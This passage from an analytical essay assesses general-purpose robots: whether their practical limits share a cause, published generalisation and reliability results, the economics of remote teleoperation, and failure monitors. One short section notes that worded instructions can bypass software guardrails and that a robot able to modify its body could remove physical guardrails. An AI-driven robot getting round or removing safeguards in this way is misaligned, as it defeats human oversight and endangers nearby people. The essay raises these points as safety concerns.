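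Independence is also less reassuring over a longer period, because the limits don't have to disappear in the same year. If limits don't return once they disappear, each has a 67 per cent chance of disappearing within five years, and the chance that all four have done so is about 20 per cent. After ten years it is about 63 per cent. A robot could also become broader without losing every limit. There is a 59 per cent chance that at least one disappears in the first year, which would free the robot for any task that only that limit had excluded.

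### Whether the limits share a cause

Better AI is the obvious candidate for a shared cause. A much better model would fail less often and make elaborately prepared workplaces less necessary, although workplace safety rules would still apply. It would also give the vendor a commercial reason to permit more tasks. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that open datasets are easing the data shortage while sensors, motors and power systems improve. They add that more funding and research could produce more accurate models of the physical world, which could in turn speed up development. According to The Economist's leader, which Infobae published in Spanish as *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), advanced AI may also soon help engineers develop better robots.

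Robot bodies may be less of an obstacle than they seem. In Asterisk's discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant leans towards thinking that poor brains have held robots back more than poor bodies. If so, a good enough model could use existing robot bodies. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* also argues that the need for quick, precise control isn't clearly a hard limit, because a sufficiently fast model could keep up with the motors.

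The sceptics' own argument gives some support to the idea that the limits share a cause. They hold that the limits reinforce one another, since unreliable robots stay in prepared workplaces and so collect little varied data. If so, relieving one limit would tend to relieve the others. Anyone who uses mutual reinforcement to explain why robots remain confined therefore can't also rely on the reassuring figure of 0.16 per cent, which assumes the limits are independent.

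Hardware is the strongest reason to doubt that all the limits would disappear together. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even with perfectly realistic simulation and the best possible learning software, hard limits on the machines would leave robots unable to do some tasks that people can. The Economist reports, for example, that wires in a robot's joints eventually break from repeated bending, and that the New York company Reflex wants its own to survive at least 20 million bends. A better AI model might help engineers choose a wire, but someone still has to make and test it. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

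A partly shared cause seems more plausible than either extreme in the toy calculation. If one event with a 20 per cent yearly chance removed unreliability, workplace restrictions and the vendor's reluctance together, and the weak body had a separate 20 per cent chance of being remedied, the chance of all four limits disappearing in the same year would be 4 per cent. That is 25 times the figure for independent limits, but a fifth of what it would be without the weak body.

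### Old arms, hard problems and disabled safeguards

Defenders of practical limits can point to older factory arms, which were also narrow partly because of cost. An owner could have moved a welding arm to a different job every month, but the engineering would have cost too much. Nobody designed that expense as a safeguard, but it helped keep arms at one task for decades.

Expense was not the only protection, however. As Barez explains, industrial safety standards were based on the assumption that engineers who knew an arm's path could contain its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A cage around everything an arm can reach would still work if a general model ran the arm, because the model can't extend that reach, but it would not work for a robot meant to walk around a house. Alt and colleagues note that existing rules still require fences or similar equipment for most tasks involving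 contact, which prevents the close cooperation with people that general robots are meant to offer. The history is reassuring about caged arms, but there is commercial pressure to use robots without cages.

An undesigned limit can also last a very long time. Brooks traces the difficulty of robot manipulation to Heinrich Ernst's work in 1961 and says it has troubled every researcher and industrial engineer since. In the toy calculation, if the weak body had only a 2 per cent yearly chance of disappearing, its chance of doing so within five years would be under 10 per cent. The chance of all four limits disappearing in that time could be no higher, whatever happened to the other three. This is a good reply for work that needs strength or fine touch, but it hardly applies to tasks that existing bodies can already perform.

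People can switch off designed limits. A cleverly worded instruction may also get past software guardrails, so Sinha and colleagues ask whether hardware could enforce some protections instead. But Alt and colleagues worry that a robot able to modify its own body could remove physical guardrails too.

Several layers of protection help only if they don't share a weakness. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If two layers relied on the same model's judgement, one misleading instruction could get through both, and the safeguards could fail together from a shared cause, just as the accidental limits can.

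Some robots have few designed layers of protection to switch off. According to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, current work keeps robots from bumping into people, which the paper calls a solved problem, but leaves the model's decisions unguarded. That problem isn't solved for humanoids. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility Robotics, says they lack even the basic red button that stops a robot. If clumsiness keeps people away from such a machine, a better model would remove their main protection before anyone had built a replacement.

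## How robots perform in unfamiliar places and on unfamiliar tasks

The sceptics' case relies heavily on the claim that manipulation skills transfer poorly to new objects, places and tasks. Several groups tested this in 2026, with success rates from 80 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The results conflict less than they appear to, because each group tested a different kind of change.

A laundry robot can face four kinds of novelty. It might work in a house where none of its training data was collected (a new place) or fold a towel unlike any in that data (a new object). The vendor might install its model on different arms (a new robot body), or the owner might ask it to load an air fryer (a new task). Developers call success in any of these cases zero-shot if the model had no training data from whatever was new. Readers need to know what was new to interpret the term, because a robot that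 can fold unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar houses may be unable to do anything else.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in new places and with new objects, but kept the tasks and the robot the same. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoid was working in them "without any new training". Its three tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

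Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules for testing Figure's humanoid robot. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a minute allowed for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. To make the bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the cover smooth. Partly finished jobs scored nothing, as did any run in which a person stepped in for safety. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand and checked that none of them appeared in the training data for those jobs. It also froze the model for each job, so nobody could adjust it after poor results in one house.

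Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A rule without partial credit makes a long job look worse than the movements that make it up. Suppose a robot picks up each of 14 toys with 96 per cent reliability, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of clearing the room is

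$$0.96^{14} \approx 0.56.$$

A robot that leaves one toy on the floor has still been some help, so 56 per cent probably understates its usefulness. But the figure is a fair measure of whether anyone could give the robot the job without having to check on it.

Figure also tested where the ability came from by training two versions of the network on identical task data. One started from random values, and the other from values learned on Index, Figure's own collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The version without Index succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts (8.3 per cent in Леви's account). Everything else stayed the same and the evaluation was blind, so pretraining on Index is the likely reason for the difference.

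However, Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a version that had no pretraining at all, which is a low bar because Helix 02 and π0.7 both started from networks already trained on images and text. The result therefore doesn't show whether pretraining on videos of people works better than the usual starting point. Separate evidence that broad pretraining helps comes from the dataset *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models*, which records 1,800 attempts on real robots, in blind trials and random order. Models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks were more successful and more robust than models trained on one task.

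Index also bears on the dispute between Brooks and Goldberg over data. Volunteers record themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras, and Levy reports that they add about 35 minutes of video every second. That is nearly six years of video a day, compared with one year in Goldberg's largest robot collection, but the videos lack motor commands and the touch data that Brooks considers essential. Adding such video raised the success rate in Figure's test about sixfold, which counts against the strongest form of Brooks's objection. However, the versions trained with and without the video both had data for the specific jobs, and collecting toys requires a much less delicate touch than lighting a match.

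Brooks had also complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets. Tests in thirty real homes with their own sofas and beds partly address this complaint, although a rented house may contain less clutter than a family's home. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the results are company figures without independent peer review, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

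In the trial, the humanoid could work in a stranger's bedroom, but only at jobs for which Figure had already trained it. Figure had collected data on toys, towels and beds in other buildings and made a separate version of the model for each job.

### Following instructions in unseen rooms

Physical Intelligence used a single version of π0.7 for all its tests. Ai and colleagues tested it in 14 scenarios across four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In each scenario, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, which covered tidying, handling furniture and cleaning up spills. The researchers report a high success rate, well above those of the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

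That rate is the share of instructions the robot followed correctly, not the share of scenarios it completed. At 90 per cent per instruction, a robot would complete a three-step scenario 73 per cent of the time and a six-step one 53 per cent. So a robot could score very high on this measure and still complete whole jobs at a rate close to Figure's 56 per cent.

Ai and colleagues also gave the robot instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. In that data, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub, so a model could do well in that scene while ignoring the instructions. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the reverse, but it depended on generated pictures of what each step should achieve.

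### A familiar job on different arms

The clearest test of π0.7 on a new robot body is folding T-shirts with UR5e arms. Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from smaller, lighter arms. π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, given three attempts each and no warm-up, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with a UR5e.

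The model used different movements from those used on the smaller robot. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table before lifting it, while π0.7 had the UR5e grip the cloth from directly above, which suits the bigger arm. In another task, a shorter robot had needed one arm to hold a bag open and the other to fill it, but π0.7 did both with a single, taller arm.

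How closely the model matched the operators is uncertain because there were few attempts. If a robot succeeds at a rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* near 0.8 and *n* at 30, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the operators' underlying rate could plausibly have been 14 points higher or lower. The operators were also new to this arm and would presumably have improved with practice. Each shirt started flat on the table, so neither the people nor the robot had to untangle it.

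The model's training data also included tasks on a pair of UR5e arms, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, but it did not include folding with those arms. A model would face a harder test on an arm that was absent from its training data.

### An unfamiliar task, with and without a coach

π0.7 often completed short tasks without help. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for any of these tasks.

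π0.7 needed a coach for longer jobs, such as the air-fryer task, which can take up to five minutes. With coaching, it could also empty the fryer and toast a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly even when coached because they could not follow the instructions well enough. On five tasks, a network trained on the coaching records guided the robot about as well as the live coach, but a person had first worked out the steps for each task.

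The scores again include partial credit. Loading the fryer is worth four points, one each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. A robot that only opened the fryer and picked up the potato would earn half the points without completing the task.

Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80 per cent for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data it is hard to know which tasks are truly unseen, since a related skill may appear under another label. This weakens the claim that the tasks are new more than the claim that the robots can do them, and a buyer who wants a robot to empty an air fryer has little reason to care whether it learned from something similar.

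The variety of the data appears to matter more than its amount. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made π0.7 much worse at short unseen tasks, while removing a random fifth reduced its performance far less. This supports the sceptics' point that robots confined to one job gather little data that would help with others.

### RoboDojo's much lower figures

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 30 models on 42 simulated tasks. The best model completed 8.8 per cent of its attempts, compared with 76 per cent for human experts controlling the same simulated robot in virtual reality. Ten models were also tested on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. The best of these, π0.5, completed 12.8 per cent of its attempts, while human teleoperators completed all of theirs. A non-profit foundation maintains the benchmark, universities will help to operate it, and no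 company takes part in the official testing.

Chen and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations for each of the 18 real tasks and for 34 of the 42 simulated ones, so the models had trained on most of these tasks. The low averages therefore mainly show how poorly the models learned hard tasks from about an hour of demonstrations or less, not that general models fail as soon as anything changes.

Eight simulated tasks use skills from the training data, such as grasping, for goals that no demonstration covered. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 1.67 per cent of attempts at these tasks, while people succeeded in about 80 per cent.

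Chen and colleagues tested models on 12 simulated tasks in a standard scene and again with different backgrounds, lighting and objects, plus up to 25 pieces of clutter. On a 100-point scale with partial credit, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and that of the overall leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, fell from 22.0 to 1.6. Unlike the averages, these drops directly support the sceptics' premise, at least for the models tested.

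### Why the figures are so far apart

| Test | What was new | Training on the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | Place and objects | Yes, in other places | 56% |
| π0.7 folding shirts with UR5e arms | Combination of robot and task | Yes, on other arms | 80% |
| π0.5 on RoboDojo's real robots | Mainly the arrangement of the objects | Yes, 100 demonstrations per task | 12.8% |
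| π0.5 on RoboDojo's simulated new tasks | Task | No, only related skills | 1.67% |

The number of attempts explains almost none of the gap. If attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2.4 points for Figure's 420 attempts and 2.5 for π0.5's 180 on RoboDojo's real robots. Figure's should be somewhat larger, since attempts in the same house share its difficulties, but still far too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Small samples are a bigger problem for individual tasks, because RoboDojo allows ten attempts at each real-robot task and one lucky grasp changes the result by ten points.

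Scoring rules explain some of the differences between results, but not the one between Figure's and RoboDojo's, because both count only completed tasks as successes. The rules matter more when a developer publishes scores with partial credit, since a robot can earn points without finishing a task. When π0.5 had to fill a pen holder using a real RoboDojo arm, it averaged 28 points out of 100 but never finished.

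Success depends heavily on the choice of task. RoboDojo includes jobs meant to expose weaknesses, such as hanging mugs, inserting a charger and taking Lego apart. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but failed every attempt at seven of the 18 real tasks. Stacking bowls and standing bottles upright accounted for 11 of its 23 successes. Figure, by contrast, picked three jobs and trained for them. Dropping a toy into a basket also requires little precision, because the toy can land anywhere inside.

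Developers can also collect as much data for a job as they think it needs, whereas RoboDojo gives every model the same modest amount. Using equal amounts makes comparisons between models fair, but it may understate what a company could achieve with a few more weeks of data collection.

RoboDojo's 30 models also did not include π0.7 or Helix 2.5. To publish a verified result, a developer must release the trained model and its code, which a company that keeps its model secret is unlikely to do. The company could have the model tested privately over a remote connection, but then the public might never learn the score. RoboDojo is therefore good evidence that published models are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about the best private ones.

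The gap in the table's last row is the most worrying for optimists, because the model had been trained on related skills and still failed almost every time. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent for a newer model on unseen tasks, which they chose themselves. Nobody yet knows how much of the difference is due to progress and how much to easier tasks.

### Which changes break a policy

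RoboDojo changes the background, lighting, objects and clutter together, so its results don't show which change hurts performance most. Changes in position probably hurt performance more than changes in lighting. Dimmer light alters the colours in the camera image but leaves a cup in the same part of it. If someone moves the camera, the cup appears elsewhere in the image, and a model that has learned to link places in the image with arm movements will reach for the wrong spot.

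Spatial Forcing, a method that gives π0.5 better information about three-dimensional layout, reduced the model's losses in the altered scenes. The model lost 67 per cent of its score with the method and 72 per cent without it.

Robots also struggle when they start or end up in an unusual position, because demonstrations mostly show a task going well and so give them few examples to follow. In RoboDojo's key task, many models failed to pass the key from one hand to the other or to line it up, then tried to insert it anyway. They had learned the sequence of movements but did not check that each step had worked. A small early error can therefore ruin the whole attempt, even if the model recognises every object correctly.

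RoboDojo's real-robot tests remove much of this difficulty. The frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions, and before each attempt an evaluator matches the objects to a stored picture of the layout. The 12.8 per cent was measured under these conditions. Figure's humanoid had no such frame in its 30 homes, but it carries its cameras on its body, so their position relative to its arms changes little from one house to the next. A robot with a camera on a tripod or shelf would lose that advantage every time someone moved the camera.

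### How quickly transfer is improving

The best independent evidence of progress comes from RoboDojo, which tested two models from the same company, π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025), with the same training data for each task. π0.5 performed several times better than π0, though still poorly. Its success rate on real robots was 12.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for π0, and its score in the altered simulated scenes was 5.8 points, compared with 0.7.

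In Physical Intelligence's own comparisons, its newer models were better at transferring tasks from one robot to another. When the company moved tasks from the large UR5e arms to a smaller robot, π0.5 did very badly on some of them, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. In the hardest of its simpler transfer tests, from two small arms to a single UR5e, π0.7 was clearly ahead of both earlier models. The three models came out over about a year.

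Figure's change is harder to measure. Helix 02 could complete a dishwasher task in 61 consecutive actions, but it relied on data from the places where it would operate. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rate for that demonstration and did not say how many attempts it took. Helix 2.5 did not use data from the homes where it operated, and Figure counted its failures. But the tasks also changed, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement between the two versions.

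Newer models aren't always better. DM0, a 2026 entry in RoboDojo, failed all 180 of its real-world attempts and moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely. The best results from a few companies are a poor guide to what a buyer would get from any given general model.

Progress has also been uneven across the four kinds of novelty. Figure has reasonable evidence that a robot can do a trained job in unfamiliar homes, and Physical Intelligence has reasonable evidence that a robot can do a trained job with different arms. For long unfamiliar tasks, π0.7 still needed a person to supply the steps, and the independent score for new tasks remains below 2 per cent. If that pattern continues, robots will be able to work in a wider range of places before they can do a much wider range of jobs. The sceptics' premise about transfer is therefore weakening first for places and objects, but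 it still largely holds for tasks.

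## How reliable a robot must be to work unsupervised

A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time can still need someone nearby, even on a familiar job in a familiar place, because it makes so many attempts. A packing robot that handles 150 items an hour, about the pace Ultra reports in its account for Physical Intelligence, handles 1,200 in an eight-hour shift. At 99 per cent, it fails about 12 times a shift, or once every 40 minutes. At 99.9 per cent, it fails about once a shift, and its owner could plausibly leave it alone until the parcels were due for collection.

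After interviewing roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that commercial warehouse robots are more than 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent. Most of these robots are purpose-built. Generalist robots have to be similarly reliable or have people available to step in when they fail.

### Long jobs and second attempts

Failures also accumulate within a single job, as with the toys in Figure's living-room test. If one failed step ruins a job of 100 steps, and the robot completes each step 99 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing is

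$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the robot would ruin nearly two jobs in three. To finish the job 99 per cent of the time, it would have to complete each step 99.99 per cent of the time. Current models are far from this on complicated work. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks in which no model managed more than four complex subtasks.

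Robots do better than the formula implies if they can try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a 100-step job with one attempt per step succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. With up to three attempts per step, the failure rate per step falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the job succeeds almost 99 per cent of the time. At the CES 2026 electronics show, a reporter for heise online watched a folding robot from the Californian company Dyna Robotics take up to five tries to catch a corner of cloth. Repeated tries make folding slow, but nobody has to step in.

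A robot can make a second attempt only if it detects that the first failed and the object is still within reach. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) distinguishes slowness from unrecoverable failure in a benchmark where an arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. If the arm is still trying when time runs out, it is classed as slow. Unrecoverable failures are those where the arm loses an item outside the workspace, leaves a dropped item where it fell or triggers a safety stop.

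PhAIL also measures the mean time between failures or assists, which is how long the robot works on average before it fails or a person has to help. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of early results for four openly available models, gives about 4 minutes, or 120 interruptions in an eight-hour shift. The best model worked at 5 per cent of human speed. A robot scores better on this measure if it works slowly. One that fails on 1 per cent of items will run ten times longer between failures if it handles 15 items an hour instead of 150, so a buyer also needs to know its speed.

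### What an unbroken run proves

Even a test of 70 attempts leaves a wide margin of error. NVIDIA calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of them could have a true success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. In 13 recent papers that Arkhangelskiy surveyed, researchers most often ran only 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none of the papers reported a margin of error.

Some companies show a long run without failures instead. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that is still believable after such a run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

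$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the packing robot at 150 items an hour, it gives the following requirements.

| Success rate per item | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Average time between failures | Clean run needed to show it | Duration of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 8 minutes | 60 items | 24 minutes |
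| 99% | 12 | 40 minutes | 300 items | 2 hours |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3,000 items | 20 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.12 | 67 hours | 30,000 items | 200 hours |

In April 2026 Generalist, a company in San Mateo, California, published several unbroken runs to introduce its general model GEN-1. With about an hour of robot data for each task, its robots folded 86 T-shirts in a row without intervention, packed more than 100 phones, folded more than 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 robot vacuums and packed more than 1,800 blocks. They also sorted car parts into kits for an hour. If every item was a success, the failure rate was below about 3.5 per cent for the shirts and about 0.17 per cent for the blocks. At those upper limits, the robots would fail on about 42 of 1,200 shirts and two of 1,200 blocks.

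These limits hold only if the company didn't pick its best run. A robot that fails on 3 per cent of shirts would fold 86 in a row about 7 per cent of the time, so a company that filmed ten attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of recording at least one without a failure. Generalist does not say how many runs it filmed. The runs were also short. At Generalist's reported 15.5 seconds a phone, packing 100 takes 26 minutes. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) reports Dyna's claim that many AI models run into errors a few hours into a shift. A half-hour video would not show those errors.

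Generalist also reports an average success rate of 99 per cent for GEN-1, against 64 per cent for its predecessor, GEN-0, and 19 per cent for a version with no pretraining. The company demonstrated six tasks but publishes the comparison for only three. GEN-0 succeeded 50 per cent of the time at servicing vacuums, 81 per cent at folding boxes and 62 per cent at packing phones, while GEN-1 reached 99 per cent on each. GEN-0's average over those three tasks is 64 per cent, so the reported averages probably cover only them.

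Generalist reported these figures itself and did not give the number of attempts. Even so, a rise from 50 to 99 per cent is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. The company says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent, and that some jobs would need a higher rate to be useful.

### Robots that have worked a whole shift

Several generalist robots have run for much longer, mostly on customers' premises, though the companies measured all the results themselves. In an internal test in 2025, a pair of arms controlled by Dyna's model DYNA-1 folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin, completing more than 850 in total. SiliconANGLE gives the total as more than 700. Dyna claims a success rate of 99.4 per cent at 60 per cent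 of human speed in a press release carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025).

On 850 napkins, that rate leaves about five failures. Since nobody intervened, the robot must have left a few bad folds and carried on. A robot's success rate therefore doesn't show how often it needs help, which may matter more to a laundry. The test is large enough to put the true failure rate between about 0.2 and 1.4 per cent. Robotics & Automation News (2025) contrasts this result with other general models, which it says level off at around 80 per cent success on complex handling tasks and often get into states they can't recover from.

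Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robot has since folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at a business called Monster Laundry, for ten commercial clients, with 99 per cent passing a quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, or about 22 a day, which a laundry can easily refold. But a towel that a worker had straightened would also pass, so the pass rate doesn't show how much of the work the robot did alone.

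Weave's robots in the San Francisco laundromat have a harder job because customers bring shorts, trousers and long-sleeved tops in every size and fabric. The extra pretraining that halved interventions by Weave's remote specialists also cut repeated missed grasps (two or more in a row) by 42 per cent. Fewer missed grasps mostly save time, while fewer interventions reduce the staff Weave needs.

Ultra published a video of one of its robots packing real orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". It doesn't define the term, and how often the robot needed help depends on the definition. If autonomy means the share of items that the robot packed without help, people helped with about 43 of 1,200 items, or one every 11 minutes. Weave, however, uses the word for the share of working time. By that definition, people controlled the robot for 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If each intervention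 lasted 5 to 10 seconds, as Weave's do, people intervened at least 100 times, or at least once every five minutes on average.

"Failure" is an equally loose word. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes a broadcast of Figure's humanoids taking turns sorting packages at the company's headquarters. Figure's chief executive, Adcock, counted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures", which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.01 per cent. But the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages with their barcodes facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the belt, errors that Adcock evidently didn't count as failures. The broadcast is good evidence that the robots could keep a belt moving all day, but not that they sorted 30,000 packages correctly.

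### Selling a robot that still needs help

A vendor can sell a robot that isn't reliable enough to work alone if it also supplies human help. Y Combinator's *InLoop Robotics*, a profile of a start-up founded in 2026, describes a service in which the customer pays a flat monthly fee and a remote operator takes over whenever the robot meets a case it can't handle. Ultra has a "team of robot pilots", according to Y Combinator's job advertisement *Senior Mechatronics Engineer*. Symbotic's *Teleoperations* describes a similar team at a warehouse automation company, where the operators' interventions also help to train the company's models.

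The arrangement saves labour if the robot does enough unaided work between interventions. Suppose a helper needs two minutes to notice a problem, understand the scene and fix it. If Ultra's robot needs help with 3.6 per cent of items, it packs about 28 items per intervention. A person working at the robot's speed would take 11 minutes to pack those, so two minutes of help replace 11 minutes of labour. With the openly available models in *Nebius Build Berlin*, two minutes of help would yield four minutes of robot work. At 5 per cent of human speed, a robot would do in that time what a person could do in 12 seconds, so the helper would work ten times as long as someone doing the job by hand.

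The two-minute figure is an assumption, but the comparison shows how much an imperfect robot's value depends on how often it fails, and why companies don't have to wait for 99.9 per cent. Material Handling Wholesaler's *AI-Powered Warehouse Robots Redefining Order Packing* puts the saving for each Ultra robot at 30 to 40 per cent a month. This sales claim is plausible for a robot that needs help every 11 minutes if one person can look after several.

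The main limit on the business is how many robots one person can look after. If each intervention takes two minutes, about six robots that each fail every 11 minutes would fully occupy one helper, as would about 20 robots that each fail every 40 minutes. *One Operator, Five Robots*, a web page summarising a podcast interview with Ambi Robotics, quotes the company as saying that former package sorters manage "one to maybe five robots". The quote is second-hand, and those operators work on site. At one robot per person, a business saves no labour unless the robot is faster than the worker it replaced.

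A helper can't work close to full capacity without making robots wait. If each robot fails at random, once every 40 minutes of work on average, a robot in a group of ten waits a little over a minute for its helper. In a group of 20, it waits between five and six minutes. But failures often come in clusters. A new kind of packaging could make every robot in a warehouse fail on the same morning, as San Francisco's power cut produced more requests at once than Waymo's staff could handle. The vendor then needs helpers it doesn't use on ordinary days, or customers who can tolerate a stoppage.

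Even with these costs, remote help makes unreliability much less of a limit, because robots can be deployed before they can do the work alone. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, claimed more than six months of eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but noted that many unusual cases had required teleoperation.

### When help comes too late

A remote helper can fix a failure only if a person or a monitor detects it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia 2026), a Stanford dissertation, develops two ways to detect trouble while the robot is working. One compares successive action chunks, the short sequences of actions the robot plans, where they overlap in time. If the chunks repeatedly specify different actions for the same moment, the robot is probably behaving erratically, and the monitor raises an alarm.

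A robot can also consistently do the wrong thing, such as pushing a key against a lock without lining it up first. For these cases, Agia uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Neither monitor needs recordings of earlier failures, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every way a job might go wrong. Agia tested them on tasks such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot.

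Monitors miss some failures and raise false alarms. If the packing robot fails 12 times a shift and its monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures, about one bad parcel a shift leaves the building. If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of items, the helper has to answer twice as many calls. A vendor can catch more failures by making the monitor more sensitive, but the extra false alarms will require more staff.

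Some errors aren't recorded as failures. In an example from NVIDIA, a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so but also put in an orange, and a simple test could score this as a success. The orange is easy to retrieve, but a wrong item in a sealed parcel may go unnoticed until a customer opens it.

A delay in remote help matters most when the robot can't safely wait. An arm holding a half-folded shirt can stop for five minutes and lose only time. If a robot tips a pan of oil, the damage is done before a helper has looked at the screen. Remote intervention therefore suits tasks that a robot can pause at almost any point. Folding and packing fit that description much better than cooking or lifting a patient.

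### Whether unreliability confines a robot or makes it dangerous

Unreliability keeps a robot out of a job when its failures cost the buyer more than the robot saves. Unreliable robots can still do jobs where mistakes cost little. The long runs so far have involved cloth, packages and small goods, where a typical failure means folding or packing something again. As long as buyers can see what mistakes cost, low reliability restricts robots to such jobs.

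Buyers can't easily detect the risk of rare, serious failures. Suppose the packing robot is 99.9 per cent reliable and one failure in 100 injures someone or breaks something valuable. A harmful failure would occur about once every 83 shifts. A buyer who tried the robot for 20 shifts would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of seeing no harmful failures, and might reasonably conclude that it was safe. A company running 100 such robots would have more than one harmful failure per shift on average.

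A company also can't show through long unbroken runs alone that a robot almost never hurts people. Even if all 30,000 packages in Figure's broadcast had passed without harm to anyone, the rule of three would only put the rate of harmful failures below one in 10,000 packages. At 1,200 packages a shift, there could still be about one harmful failure every eight shifts. This is one reason to limit a robot's force or keep people out of its reach.

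The sceptics are right that failures slow adoption, but as robots become more reliable, more people can be put at risk and the total harm can increase. A robot that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability fails a tenth as often, but if customers then buy 20 times as many, the fleet as a whole fails twice as often. Owners might also respond by removing the person standing beside each robot, who could have pulled a colleague away or pressed the stop button.

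Scoring robots by success rate can also reward the wrong behaviour. PhAIL counts a safety stop as a failure, which makes sense in a test of productivity, but stopping may be the best thing a robot can do when a hand is in the way. Some of GEN-1's reliability comes from improvised recoveries, such as using its second hand to regrasp a washer that has slipped. Generalist acknowledges that such improvisation can be a liability, and gives reaching for falling objects as an example. A robot reaching for a falling phone could hit a person who is reaching for it too.

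## How much work it takes to teach a robot a new task

The robots that completed the long unbroken runs had all been trained for the job they were doing. If every new job needs its own training project, an owner will give a robot few jobs, however general its model is. Developers usually describe the size of such a project in hours of demonstrations. Recent figures range from about one hour to ten, but in a factory those hours can be a small part of the work.

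### Packing a bag at a Siemens factory

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project from start to finish, for a task that a new worker could probably learn in minutes. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a robot had to pick a transparent bag from a pile and push it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box. Each bag held a manual and a connector cable. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

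The team began in a laboratory with a copy of the work cell, a pair of UR7e arms and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as the starting model. Operators steered the arms with a virtual-reality headset, and the engineers spent a lot of effort making this control smooth and safe. They recorded around 900 episodes, each a single attempt to pack a bag. People shake a bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap without thinking, but the robot couldn't copy either action. Instead, the team had one arm lift the bag so that gravity settled the contents, and the other press down whatever stuck out.

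They then had about two weeks on the factory floor, where they made the task harder in three rounds:

1. In 693 episodes, the bin held only a few bags, with their contents already settled at one end, and the arm could grasp every bag where it lay.
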